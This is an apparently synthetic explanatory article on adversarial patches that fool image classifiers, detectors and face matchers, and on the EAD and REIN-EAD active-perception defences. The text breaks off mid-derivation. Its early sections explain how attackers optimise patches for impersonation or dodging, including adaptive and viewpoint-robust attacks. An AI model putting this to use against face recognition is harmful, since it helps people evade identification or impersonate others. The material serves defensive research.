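# Active perception as a defence against adversarial patches

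## What is an adversarial patch, and why does a single-image classifier accept it?

An adversarial patch is a localised pattern, usually printed on paper or cloth, that makes a computer vision model give a wrong answer when it is in view. An attacker computes the pattern by numerical optimisation and wears it as glasses or a T-shirt, sticks it on a road sign or hangs it on a billboard. Most defences work on the single image that contains the patch. They try to clean the image or train the model to be less sensitive to such patterns. In active perception, the system instead moves its camera, collects more views and combines them before giving a final answer. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence of this kind, called EAD, and *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) presents its successor, REIN-EAD.

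The standard example of a patch comes from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a table with a banana on it and gave the picture to VGG16, a widely used image classifier, which returned "banana" with 97% confidence. When they added a printed sticker to the table, VGG16 returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster, pasted into test images as a control, fooled the classifiers much less often, so the sticker does not work by looking like a toaster in any ordinary sense.

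### How a classifier and a face matcher reach an answer

A digital image is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A typical classifier passes this grid through layers of small filters to produce a coarser grid of local features, each of which summarises one region of the picture. It averages the features over all positions, and a final layer turns the average into one score per class. The classifier then picks the class with the highest score. Since the final layer is linear, scoring every position first and averaging afterwards gives the same result. Each position therefore contributes its own score for each class, and there is no limit on how large that score can be.

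*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses this picture to explain why small patches succeed. One reason is that each local feature in ResNet-50, another standard classifier, depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels. This is larger than a normal input image, so a patch in one corner can influence votes almost everywhere. In the paper's experiments, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong votes on ImageNet photographs from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final answer was wrong 99.9% of the time.

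The other reason the classifier accepts the patch is the size of the wrong votes. On ImageNette, an easier set with ten classes, the patch raised the share of wrong votes to only 56.4%, yet the final answer was wrong for 99.1% of the images. The corrupted positions produced extremely large scores, which can dominate an average. Suppose that 40 positions favour "banana" by 3 points each and 9 positions favour "toaster" by 20 points each. Banana gets 120 points and toaster gets 180, so the classifier outputs "toaster".

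Brown and colleagues gave a compatible but less mechanical explanation. Training images often contain several objects but carry only one label, so a classifier has to learn which item stands out most, and a patch can stand out more than any real object. Brown's team therefore expected a patch to do little harm elsewhere in the picture when the model was an object detector, which draws a box around every object it finds. But detectors use context from the whole scene, and *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) points out that a patch can disturb predictions for objects some distance away.

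Face recognition differs in the last step, because the system must handle people who were not in its training data. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes the method behind the face matcher in the EAD experiments. The network takes an aligned face crop of 112 by 112 pixels and returns an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that can be treated as a direction in 512-dimensional space. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs towards a common direction and keeps an angular gap between different people. To compare two photographs, the system takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. A cosine above a fixed threshold counts as a match.

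Wu and colleagues' threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.24, which is an angle of about 76 degrees. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are close to 90 degrees apart. By this rough estimate, an attacker needs to turn an embedding by only about 14 degrees to match a stranger.

### What the attacker optimises

Wu and colleagues write the attacker's problem for a three-dimensional scene in one line, given here with slightly simplified notation:

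$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(f(A(o_s, p; s)),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, an array of colour values between 0 and 1. The camera state $s$ is the camera's position and direction, and $o_s$ is the image it would take from there if the scene held no patch. The applying function $A$ projects the patch into that image with the size and slant it would have from $s$. The model under attack is $f$, and $y$ is the correct answer. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_s$ means the average over camera states, and the attacker searches for the patch that makes the average loss as high as possible.

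With this objective, any error counts as a success. An attacker who wants a particular error changes the quantity being averaged. Brown and colleagues maximised the log-probability of "toaster", and an attacker of a face matcher can maximise the cosine similarity with a chosen person's embedding.

The attacker searches for the patch by gradient ascent. They sample some camera states, render the patch into the images, run the model and compute whether a small increase in each value in the patch would raise or lower the loss. They then move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat the cycle. Wu and colleagues ran their pixel-based attacks for 150 cycles with a step of 1.5/255 of the colour range, so each value could change by up to 88% of the range from black to white.

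In EAD's main face tests, the attacker can adjust roughly 3,000 numbers to push a single cosine similarity across a threshold. The patch covers 8% of a 112 by 112 pixel face crop, which is about 1,000 of its 12,544 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values.

The average over camera states matters because patterns optimised for one image often stop working after a small change of angle or lighting. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings of this problem and addresses it with expectation over transformation, which includes those changes in the optimisation. Each step samples new rotations, scales, lighting conditions or full three-dimensional poses, and adjusts the pattern to do better on average across the sample. For 1,000 images altered this way, each tested under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier returned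 the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 textures on simulated three-dimensional objects, seen from random poses, the figure was 83.4%.

Later face attacks apply the same idea to the viewpoint. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) introduced Face3DAdv (3DAdv from here on), which optimises a face patch over both flat and three-dimensional transformations. Wu and colleagues describe it as robust to viewpoint changes of up to 15 degrees to either side. A viewpoint-robust patch is one optimised over many camera positions so that it still works when the viewpoint changes.

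Athalye and colleagues found, however, that making an object adversarial across a wider range of transformations generally requires changing it more. A patch can also score very well on the objective, which is an average over views, and still fail from one view in ten. A defender who can move the camera therefore has a reason to look for the views where the patch fails.

### Kinds of attack

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, and either queries the model and uses its outputs to improve the patch, or builds the patch on other models and hopes that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by optimising a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. *PatchCleanser* (2021) cites a black-box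 attack that finds its patches by reinforcement learning.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence in full and designs the patch to beat it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition in its benchmark. A white-box attack on a face matcher is not necessarily adaptive, because it can ignore any defence placed in front of the matcher. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that yields no useful gradient. The standard way round this is to run the step normally when computing the output, but to compute gradients as if it had left the image unchanged. Non-adaptive attacks alone are a fairly weak test of a defence.

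A patch can attack face recognition through impersonation, where the system identifies the wearer as a chosen other person, or through dodging, where the system fails to match the wearer to their own photographs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the intended error occurs, so a defender wants it low. Studies of object detectors more often report average precision, a score that combines missed objects, false alarms and box accuracy. A defender wants this score to be high.

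### Defences that work on one image

Wu and colleagues call a defence passive when it works on the image it receives and cannot obtain another. The oldest passive defence in their comparison is JPEG compression, which splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds away fine detail. This is meant to remove the adversarial pattern too. It helps against faint noise spread over a whole image, but much less against a patch. In *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018), a patch on 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%. Compression at quality 80 raised it only to 18.1%. Quality 10 raised it to 53.1%, but accuracy on clean images was then only 60.3%.

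Naseer and colleagues' own method, local gradient smoothing, relies on the abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels in a typical patch. It measures these changes in small overlapping windows and dims the regions where they are strongest. Against the same patch, it restored accuracy to 70.9%.

Segment and Complete (SAC), from Liu and colleagues, trains a second network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch and blanks them out. Because an attacker may also fool that network, a completion step extends the marked area to cover every square that could plausibly be the patch. This step provably covers the whole patch if the first marking was close enough and the patch has an expected shape and size. Against patches of 100 by 100 pixels, SAC raised a detector's score from 14.4% to 45.0%, with no loss on clean images.

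PatchZero, by Xu and others (2023), also finds the patch pixels and overwrites them. Its training is so similar to SAC's that Wu and colleagues used one trained segmenter for both, so in their results the two defences differ only in what they do after locating the patch.

Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), by Tong Wu and others (2019), changes the model rather than the image. It is a form of adversarial training in which the developer pastes freshly optimised rectangles onto the training images and trains the network to classify the images correctly.

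DIFFender uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures from text. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, it uses two tuned prompts, one to locate the patch and one to paint in what the patch covers. It lowered average precision on clean images from 92.7% to 86.6%, but Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild it from incomplete code, so the original may perform better.

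### Where passive defence stands in 2025 and 2026

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) compared many of these methods on person detection under adaptive white-box attack. AdvPatch is a printed square that hides its wearer from the detector, and AdvTexture covers a whole outfit. The scores are average precision in percent.

| Defence | No patch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
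| Local gradient smoothing | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
| PatchZero | 96.2 | 38.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 |

Local gradient smoothing was very effective in its own paper but did worse here than no defence. PatchZero gained about one point. Jedi, which looks for regions of unusually high randomness, was the best of the image-cleaning methods and reached 64.4% against AdvPatch. All of these methods performed very poorly against the clothing.

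PBCAT also uses adversarial training. During training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The method divides that patch into 64 pieces and keeps the half to which the detector is most sensitive. It also adds noise to the entire image, too faint for people to notice. A version trained on square patches alone scored 35.4% against AdvPatch, no better than the undefended detector, and adding the noise raised the score to 72.8%. These are strong results for a method that uses a single image, and they make PBCAT a much stronger point of comparison for active perception than the defences in the original EAD comparison. However, the scores come from digital tests, in which the attacker's pattern is pasted or rendered into the image.

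Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of attack, using 94,000 images. Without a defence, person detection averaged 30.7%; SAC raised this to 60.9%, DIFFender to 56.2% and the best method, NutNet, to 76.5%. Adaptive attacks changed the ranking. SAC was easy to bypass, and local gradient smoothing failed against attackers who optimised their patches to be smoother. DIFFender resisted adaptive attacks better than NutNet because the randomness in a diffusion model makes gradients hard to use.

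The benchmark also shows that a learned patch finder depends heavily on its training examples. SAC scored 4.2% against AdvCloak, a type of patch outside its training set. After retraining on the new, more varied collection, which also excluded AdvCloak, it scored 71.3%. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) likewise says that the shortage of patch datasets seriously limits new defences.

Certified defences avoid this dependence by proving that no patch within stated limits can change the answer. The limits are strict and often consist of a known maximum size and number of patches. In Zheng and colleagues' test with one patch and the YOLOv3 detector, the two certified methods reached about 69%, while the best uncertified ones exceeded 86%.

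Attacks have also improved. The patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) cut the YOLOv9 detector's score to 6.95% when the attacker optimised them on that same detector. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports the result stated in its title.

### Active perception

If a patch covers the part of an image needed to classify it correctly, no passive defence can recover that part. Blanking out the patch or painting over it doesn't restore the missing information, though another image might contain it.

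Two papers from 1988, which Wu and colleagues cite as the origin of their approach, made this a research programme. Ruzena Bajcsy's *Active Perception* treated seeing as a control problem, in which what the system has worked out so far should determine how it sets and moves its sensors next. The sensor can be an ordinary camera. The perception is active because the system chooses where and how to look to answer a question about the scene.

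*Active Vision*, by John Aloimonos, Isaac Weiss and Amit Bandyopadhyay, supplied the mathematical case for moving the observer. It studied classic problems such as recovering the shape of a surface from its shading, texture or outline. For a fixed observer, these problems can have several solutions, or solutions that change greatly with small errors in the image. The paper showed that many of them become well-behaved when the observer moves in a known way. For example, an oval outline in one image may be a circular plate tilted away from the camera or an oval plate facing it, and no amount of processing will tell which. If the camera moves to the side, the outlines of the two plates change differently, which distinguishes them.

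Unlike those scenes, a viewpoint-robust patch is designed to mislead the observer, and its maker has optimised it to work on average across the positions the camera might visit. Moving the camera therefore helps only if the patch fails from some view the camera can reach, or if several views together contain enough evidence to outweigh it.

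## How does an agent learn where to look and how to combine the views?

EAD has two parts that learn together. The perception model combines the current view with the agent's belief, an internal record of what it has seen so far, and predicts an answer. The policy uses the same belief to choose the next camera movement. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences for robots that move through their surroundings, presents EAD as the active alternative to passive defences.

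### One episode

Suppose a man wears glasses with a printed patch that makes a face matcher mistake him for someone else. The camera starts at a random angle to his face and takes a picture, which the perception model turns into an initial belief and prediction. The model has no earlier picture to compare it with, so the patch may well succeed at this point. The policy uses the belief to compute a rotation, such as 8 degrees left and 3 degrees up, and the camera moves there and takes a second picture. The perception model combines this picture with the existing belief to produce a new belief and prediction, and the policy chooses another rotation. In the face experiments, the agent takes four pictures, and its answer is the prediction after the fourth.

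Wu and colleagues write one step of this loop as

$$\{\hat y_t,\, b_t\} = f(o'_t,\, b_{t-1};\, \theta), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(b_t;\, \phi)$$

Here $o'_t$ is the view at step $t$ with the patch in it, $b_t$ is the belief, $\hat y_t$ is the prediction and $a_t$ is the movement. The perception model $f$ has adjustable weights $\theta$, and the policy $\pi$ has adjustable weights $\phi$. The belief goes into both the next prediction and the next movement, which is what "recurrent feedback" means. A patch that corrupts the first view can therefore also influence where the camera goes next.

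### The decision process

The formal framework is a partially observable Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, an agent is in some state and takes an action, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations and does not see the full situation directly. For a scene $x$, EAD's version is very simple:

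$$s_t = (h_t, v_t), \qquad a_t = (\Delta h, \Delta v), \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t, \qquad o_t = \mathcal{R}(s_t, x)$$

The state is the camera's yaw $h$ (its angle to the left or right) and its pitch $v$ (its angle up or down). An action is a change in each. If the camera is at (5°, 0°) and the policy outputs (−8°, +3°), the camera moves to (−3°, 3°). $\mathcal{R}$ is a renderer, a program that draws the scene as the camera would see it from state $s_t$. The process has no reward, because EAD learns directly from the prediction loss.

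The word "rotation" is slightly misleading here. The projection formula keeps the camera at a constant distance from the centre of the scene, so the camera moves around the face on a sphere and keeps pointing at it. A security camera turning on a fixed mount would instead see the same side of the face in a different part of the picture.

The simulation is also simpler than using a physical camera, because the camera moves exactly where the policy sends it, there is no motion blur, and the person holds still for the whole episode.

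For faces, the camera can move up to 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) to either side and 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) up or down. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* explains that such limits stop the agent from "cheating" by moving to an angle that hides the patch. They do so for faces, since a flat patch seen from 20 degrees to the side still appears at 94% of its width. 3DAdv patches keep working up to 15 degrees to either side, so the agent also cannot move far beyond the angles for which the attacker prepared.

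The limits on camera movement are much looser for the other tasks. In REIN-EAD's tests on scanned everyday objects, the camera can move 90 degrees to either side and directly overhead. A patch on the front of an object is almost invisible from those positions. Moving around a patch is a good defence where it is possible, but it is easier than seeing past a patch that stays in view. For cars, the camera can move up to 60 degrees to either side of its starting direction, where a flat patch appears half as wide.

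### The network for faces

EAD's face system starts with IResNet-50, a face network already trained with the ArcFace method, which turns each picture into an embedding of 512 numbers. Wu and colleagues kept this network's weights fixed while training EAD. The agent adds each new embedding as a row in a table, so after four pictures the table has four rows and 512 columns.

A second network takes the table as input. It is a variant of the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and others introduced in 2021 to choose actions from a record of what has happened so far. A transformer compares the rows with one another and uses their content to compute how much each should contribute to the result. In EAD, it produces the next rotation and one fused embedding of 512 numbers for the face. The system then compares the fused embedding with the embedding of a reference photograph in the usual way.

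In practice, the belief is therefore the table of embeddings and whatever the transformer computes from them. Keeping the rows separate lets the transformer learn to discount a row that does not fit with the rest. A plain average would give a badly corrupted view the same weight as a good one.

The design is also limited because the patch attacks IResNet-50 itself, and EAD does nothing to make that network more robust. If the patch removes all trace of the wearer's identity from all four embeddings, the transformer cannot recover it. IResNet-50 is frozen and holds about 43.6 million of the system's 57.3 million weights, so training adjusts only the remaining 13.7 million or so.

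The transformer receives only embeddings, not the camera's angles, so the policy has to infer from the embeddings where the camera is and where it has been. But ArcFace training pulls the embeddings of all photographs of a person together regardless of pose, so they probably contain only weak information about the viewing angle. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* reports that EAD often returns to viewpoints it has already visited, and this weak angle information may be one reason.

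Other tasks use the same arrangement with different networks. For object detection, Wu and colleagues take a 4 by 4 grid of local features from YOLOv5n, a small detector. They treat the grid as 16 rows of 512 numbers, fuse these with the rows from earlier views, and put the result back into the detector, which then draws the bounding boxes. REIN-EAD's object classifier chooses among 176 classes using a Swin Transformer, an image network that outputs 768 numbers per view.

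### Training through a renderer

The perception model is the easier part to train. The developer gives it several views of a known person and adjusts its weights to lower the loss. Wu and colleagues train on 2,500 people. During training, an extra layer turns the fused embedding into one probability per person, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct person. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 0.2 to about 82%.

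The policy is harder because there are no correct camera movements to learn from. A movement is good if the picture it leads to improves the prediction, and the training method has to trace that connection backwards. For two views with one movement between them, the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_2}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_2}{\partial o'_2}\cdot\frac{\partial o'_2}{\partial s_2}\cdot\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial a_1}\cdot\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial \phi}$$

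Read from right to left, the four factors measure how a small change in the policy's weights affects the movement, how the movement affects the camera's angles, how the angles affect the second picture, and how that picture affects the loss. Three of them are easy to compute. The factor for the movement's effect on the angles is 1 for each angle, because the new state is the old state plus the movement.

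The difficult factor is $\partial o'_2 / \partial s_2$, which describes how every pixel changes when the camera turns slightly. A physical camera does not provide this information, and neither do most graphics programs. A conventional renderer assigns each pixel to one triangle of a surface, and this discrete choice has no useful gradient.

Wu and colleagues get the missing factor from EG3D, a neural network that generates three-dimensional faces and can render them from any angle. All its operations are differentiable. They obtain faces of particular people by searching for the internal code that makes EG3D reproduce a given photograph from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity pictures. They call the resulting set of faces CelebA-3D.

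A single photograph does not show the whole head, so EG3D fills in the rest from what it learned from other faces. When Wu and colleagues compared renderings from random angles with the original photographs, the average cosine similarity was 0.58, well above the matching threshold of 0.24, so the face matcher usually recognises the reconstructed faces as the same people. The reconstructions are not exact copies, though, and the policy learns from the side views that EG3D fills in.

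Training the perception model and the movement policy together from scratch was unstable. An untrained perception model predicts poorly, so its loss is a poor guide to which movements are useful, and the policy learns to make irrational ones. Wu and colleagues therefore train in two phases. For the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data), the camera moves at random and only the perception model learns. These pictures can be prepared in advance, so this phase takes fairly little compute. For the next 50 epochs, the policy controls the camera and both parts learn together. The setting for patched data is 0.4, so roughly 40% of the training examples contain a patch.

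In the joint phase, a training episode goes through the following cycle:

1. Start from a random camera angle, render the view and add the patch.
2. Compute the belief and the movement, move the camera and render the next view with the same patch.
3. Compute the new prediction and its loss.
4. Update the weights of both parts, then continue from the current position with another pair of views.

An episode of four views therefore contains two updates. Each update covers only one movement and its immediate result, so a movement gets no credit for leading to a good view two or three steps later. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy is greedy, but they chose short segments to update often and save computation. Memory is a serious constraint, since tracing gradients through all four steps takes almost 90 gigabytes on a graphics card.

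Some defences that use feedback from an agent do not need this kind of training. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses the attention and responses of an already trained robot-control model to decide which part of the image to alter, without any further training.

### Random noise as a substitute for adversarial patches

The training objective requires patches that deceive the model. Computing them during training is slow because each one needs its own optimisation. It also ties the defence to a particular kind of attack, so the model may fail against others. Wu and colleagues avoid both problems by filling the patch area with random noise, drawing each colour value independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. They call this the Uniform Superset Approximation for Adversarial Patches (USAP).

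The name refers to the claim that a set of $N$ random patches will contain every adversarial patch if $N$ goes to infinity. In the implementation, $N$ corresponds to the number of training epochs.

For ordinary digital images the claim about infinity is true, because each colour value has only 256 possible levels and an endless series of random draws will eventually produce every combination. It has no bearing on actual training. With about 3,000 colour values in each patch of the main face tests, the number of possible patches is

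$$256^{3000} \approx 10^{7200}$$

By comparison, training lasts only 100 epochs. REIN-EAD's face training set, which also covers 2,500 people, has about 50,000 images, so even a new patch for every image in every epoch would make only 5 million ($5 \times 10^6$) patches. The training patches are also larger than the test patches, at 10% of the image, so there are even more possibilities.

Coverage only requires each adversarial patch to have a random patch fairly close to it. But random patches are all very similar to one another. They look like the static on an old television, with no smooth areas and an average brightness very close to the middle of the range. The chance that the average over 3,000 random values exceeds 0.55 is less than one in $10^{20}$. 3DAdv searches among the outputs of a face generator, so its patches are smooth and resemble parts of a face, and a training run on noise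 will never produce anything close to them.

EAD nevertheless does well against such patches in simulation, so the noise may help for another reason, most likely by acting as a kind of occlusion. Noise on the glasses hides part of the face and gives no information about who the person is, so the perception model learns to rely on the rest of the face and on the other views. That would help against many kinds of patch, but it doesn't guarantee protection against any of them. Noise also gives the model no practice with a patch that pushes the model's prediction strongly and consistently towards one wrong person.

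### Learning by trial and error

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, which comes from largely the same team, argues that EAD's greedy policy goes back to old viewpoints, that its training needs a differentiable renderer, and that gradients through a simulation take a lot of computation and can become unstable. Its method, REIN-EAD, keeps EAD's basic loop and frozen image network but trains the policy by reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and makes the more rewarding actions more likely.

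The algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method from 2017. The agent first runs many episodes with its current policy and records the beliefs, movements and rewards. The movements need some randomness so that the agent explores. In the object classifier, the agent draws each movement during training from a bell curve centred on the policy's output. In testing, it uses the output itself.

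PPO then estimates an advantage $\hat A_t$ for each movement, which measures how much better things went afterwards than expected. The expectation comes from a small additional network, the value head, which learns to predict future reward from the belief. The policy's weights change so as to increase

$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid b_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid b_t)}$$

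The ratio $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the movement divided by the old one (strictly, probability densities, since an angle can take any value). If a movement had a positive advantage, making it more probable increases the objective, but with $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, the increase stops once the movement is 20% more probable than before. This limits how much a lucky episode can change the policy at once.

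None of these steps requires knowing how the pixels change with the camera angle. The agent needs only the pictures and the rewards, so it can train in any simulator. REIN-EAD could therefore train on scanned objects in a conventional renderer and on cars in CARLA, a driving simulator. For faces it still trains in EG3D, to keep the comparison with EAD fair. The method also removes the memory problem of long gradient chains, and the face agent now has 16 steps, compared with four in EAD.

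The same method could in principle train a physical camera, but it would take a long time. The object classifier went through 150,000 episodes in its joint training phase. At ten seconds per episode, a real camera would have to move continuously for more than 17 days, with someone or something changing the objects and the patches.

The perception model still learns by ordinary gradient descent on labelled examples, and REIN-EAD keeps the two-phase schedule, with random movements first and joint training afterwards. Its loss has an extra term:

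$$\sum_t \Big[\mathcal{L}(\hat y_t, y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\hat y_t)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\hat y) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the predicted probabilities $p_k$ are. With two possible answers, a prediction of 50% for each has an entropy of 0.69, and a prediction of 99% for one of them has an entropy of 0.06. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the entropy penalty. Adversarial inputs often produce uncertain predictions, so the penalty encourages the model to look for evidence that resolves the uncertainty. But a patch can also make a model confidently wrong, and a confident wrong answer also has low entropy. The ordinary loss has to correct for this, which it can do in training because the right answer is available.

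Labelled examples are also important for stable training. In the REIN-EAD experiments, training on the reinforcement signal alone, without the perception model's loss, made the final loss rise quickly, fluctuate wildly and fail to converge.

### The reward

A simple reward would be to wait until the last step and pay the agent according to its final prediction. After 16 steps, however, it would be hard to tell which movements had contributed to the result. REIN-EAD instead gives a reward after every step:

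$$r_t = \mathcal{L}_{t-1} - \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_t$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the prediction loss at step $t$, and $\gamma = 0.95$ is the discount factor. A movement that leads to a better prediction lowers the loss and earns a larger reward. Computing the loss requires the correct answer, so the reward is available only during training. After training, the policy uses only the belief.

Reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of the rewards, in which a reward at step $t$ counts $\gamma^{t-1}$ times. For an episode with $H$ movements, this sum is

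$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1} r_t \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\mathcal{L}_{t-1} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t}\mathcal{L}_t \;=\; \mathcal{L}_0 - \gamma^{H}\mathcal{L}_H$$

The first sum on the right is $\mathcal{L}_0 + \gamma\mathcal{L}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\mathcal{L}_{H-1}$, and the sum subtracted from it is $\gamma\mathcal{L}_1 + \dots + \gamma^H\mathcal{L}_H$. The terms they share cancel, as in any telescoping sum, leaving $\mathcal{L}_0 - \gamma^H\mathcal{L}_H$.

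Take an episode with three movements in which the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2, then to 0.5 and finally to 0.2:

| Step | Loss | Probability of the right answer | Reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 14% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.2 | 30% | 2.0 − 0.95 × 1.2 = 0.860 | 0.860 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 61% | 1.2 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.725 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 82% | 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.310 | 0.280 |

The discounted rewards add up to 1.83. The short formula gives the same number: $2.0 - 0.95^3 \times 0.2 = 1.83$.

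The policy cannot influence the initial loss $\mathcal{L}_0$, which depends on where the camera starts. For a fixed number of steps, it can therefore increase the total reward only by lowering the final loss, whatever the losses in between. Suppose the first movement leads to a worse view, and the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.6 before falling to 0.5 and 0.2. The first reward is now −0.47, but the second is 2.125, and the total is again 1.83. EAD's training would discourage that first movement because it evaluates each movement by the next picture. REIN-EAD's reward allows the policy to move through a worse view to reach a better one.

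The formula rewards the agent even when nothing improves. If the loss stays at 2.0, the agent receives $2.0 - 0.95 \times 2.0 = 0.1$ at every step. This does no harm while all episodes have the same length, since it doesn't change which final loss is best. But if the agent could decide when to stop, it could increase its total reward by waiting, without learning anything about the face, because the factor $\gamma^H$ gets smaller as the episode gets longer. A version that stops as soon as it is sure would therefore need a different reward.

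*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* presents this reward as equivalent to its full training objective, the final loss and the entropy penalty, but the derivation covers only the loss. The entropy penalty is used to train the perception model and does not appear in the reward, so it affects the policy only through that model's beliefs and predictions.

### Patches computed in advance

REIN-EAD also replaces the random noise with real adversarial patches during training. It computes these patches once, before training starts, using a procedure called Offline Adversarial Patch Approximation (OAPA). OAPA attacks only the image network, using projected gradient ascent, which is the attacker's usual search with the colour values kept within the allowed range. For the object classifier, this takes 30 rounds per patch on a single view.

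Computing the patches in advance makes sense because the image network is frozen, so a patch that fools it at the start of training still fools it at the end. In ordinary adversarial training, such as the DOA defence, the network under attack keeps changing, so the developer has to keep computing new patches.

Unlike the noise, these patches let the agent practise against patterns that actively push towards a wrong answer. However, they weaken the claim that the defence is "adversary-agnostic", or assumes nothing about the attacker. The noise in EAD came close to this description. OAPA assumes an attacker who follows the gradient of the image network, as several of the attacks in the tests do. One of them, MIM, is essentially the same procedure with momentum, which makes each step continue partly in the direction of the previous ones. The paper's result tables mark the versions of SAC and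 PatchZero that trained on adversarial patches, but not REIN-EAD. The fair comparison for REIN-EAD is with those marked versions.

OAPA patches are also made to attack only the image network, not the transformer that fuses the views or the policy that moves the camera. REIN-EAD therefore never trains against a patch designed to account for the camera's movements and the memory.

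## Why do more views help, and which part of the defence does the work?

More views help an agent if some of them contain evidence that the patch has not corrupted. They can also help if the agent recognises that several misleading views have a common cause and stops counting them as independent evidence.

### Counting one error three times

Suppose Anna is wearing glasses with a patch that makes her look like Ben to a face matcher. An agent starts by treating Anna and Ben as equally likely, then takes five pictures. The patch is clearly visible in three of them, and the matcher rates each of these as 20 times more likely to come from Ben than from Anna. The patch barely shows in the other two, and the matcher rates each of these as 5 times more likely to come from Anna than from Ben.

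If the pictures were independent pieces of evidence, the agent could apply Bayes' rule by multiplying the ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{Ben}\mid\text{views})}{P(\text{Anna}\mid\text{views})} = \frac{20\times 20\times 20}{5\times 5} = 320$$

The agent would be more than 99% sure that it was looking at Ben. But the pictures are not independent, because a single printed pattern produced all three votes for him. Once the agent has seen the pattern work from one angle, it should expect it to work from similar angles, whoever is wearing the glasses. If it counts the three patched pictures as one source, the result changes to

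$$\frac{20}{5\times 5} = 0.8$$

which favours Anna by 1.25 to 1. An agent that recognised the pattern as a patch could go further and ignore those pictures altogether, since the glasses would make almost anyone look like Ben. The remaining evidence would favour Anna by 25 to 1.

In the example, an extra view helps if the patch barely shows in it. One more such picture would raise the odds for Anna from 1.25:1 to 6.25:1. A fourth picture of the patch would leave the odds unchanged if the agent counts all patched pictures as one source, and would cut them by a factor of 20 if it treats each as a separate source.

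Plain averaging has the same weakness. If the errors in any two views have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error over $n$ views is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for one view. With independent errors, 16 views cut the variance to a sixteenth. With a correlation of 0.9, four views cut it by only 7.5% and 16 views by 9.4%.

Views of a 3DAdv patch are probably closer to the correlated case. Wu and colleagues tested these patches on the undefended face matcher while varying the camera's yaw and pitch together by up to 15 degrees. Impersonation still succeeded 88.35% of the time, so the matcher makes the same mistake on most nearby views.

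Neither EAD nor REIN-EAD carries out the Bayesian calculation explicitly. Their transformers have to learn from examples how much each view should count.

### What the two theorems prove

Wu and colleagues explain EAD's success through information theory. The central quantity is the conditional mutual information between the next view $o_t$ and the correct label $y$, given the belief $b_{t-1}$ from earlier views:

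$$I(o_t;\, y \mid b_{t-1}) = H(y\mid b_{t-1}) - H(y\mid b_{t-1}, o_t)$$

This is the average drop in uncertainty about the label when the new view arrives, with uncertainty measured as entropy. The theorem concerns a training objective called InfoNCE, in which the model receives $K$ scenes and $K$ labels and has to match each scene with its own label. In its usual form (the REIN-EAD paper prints the constant differently), the result is

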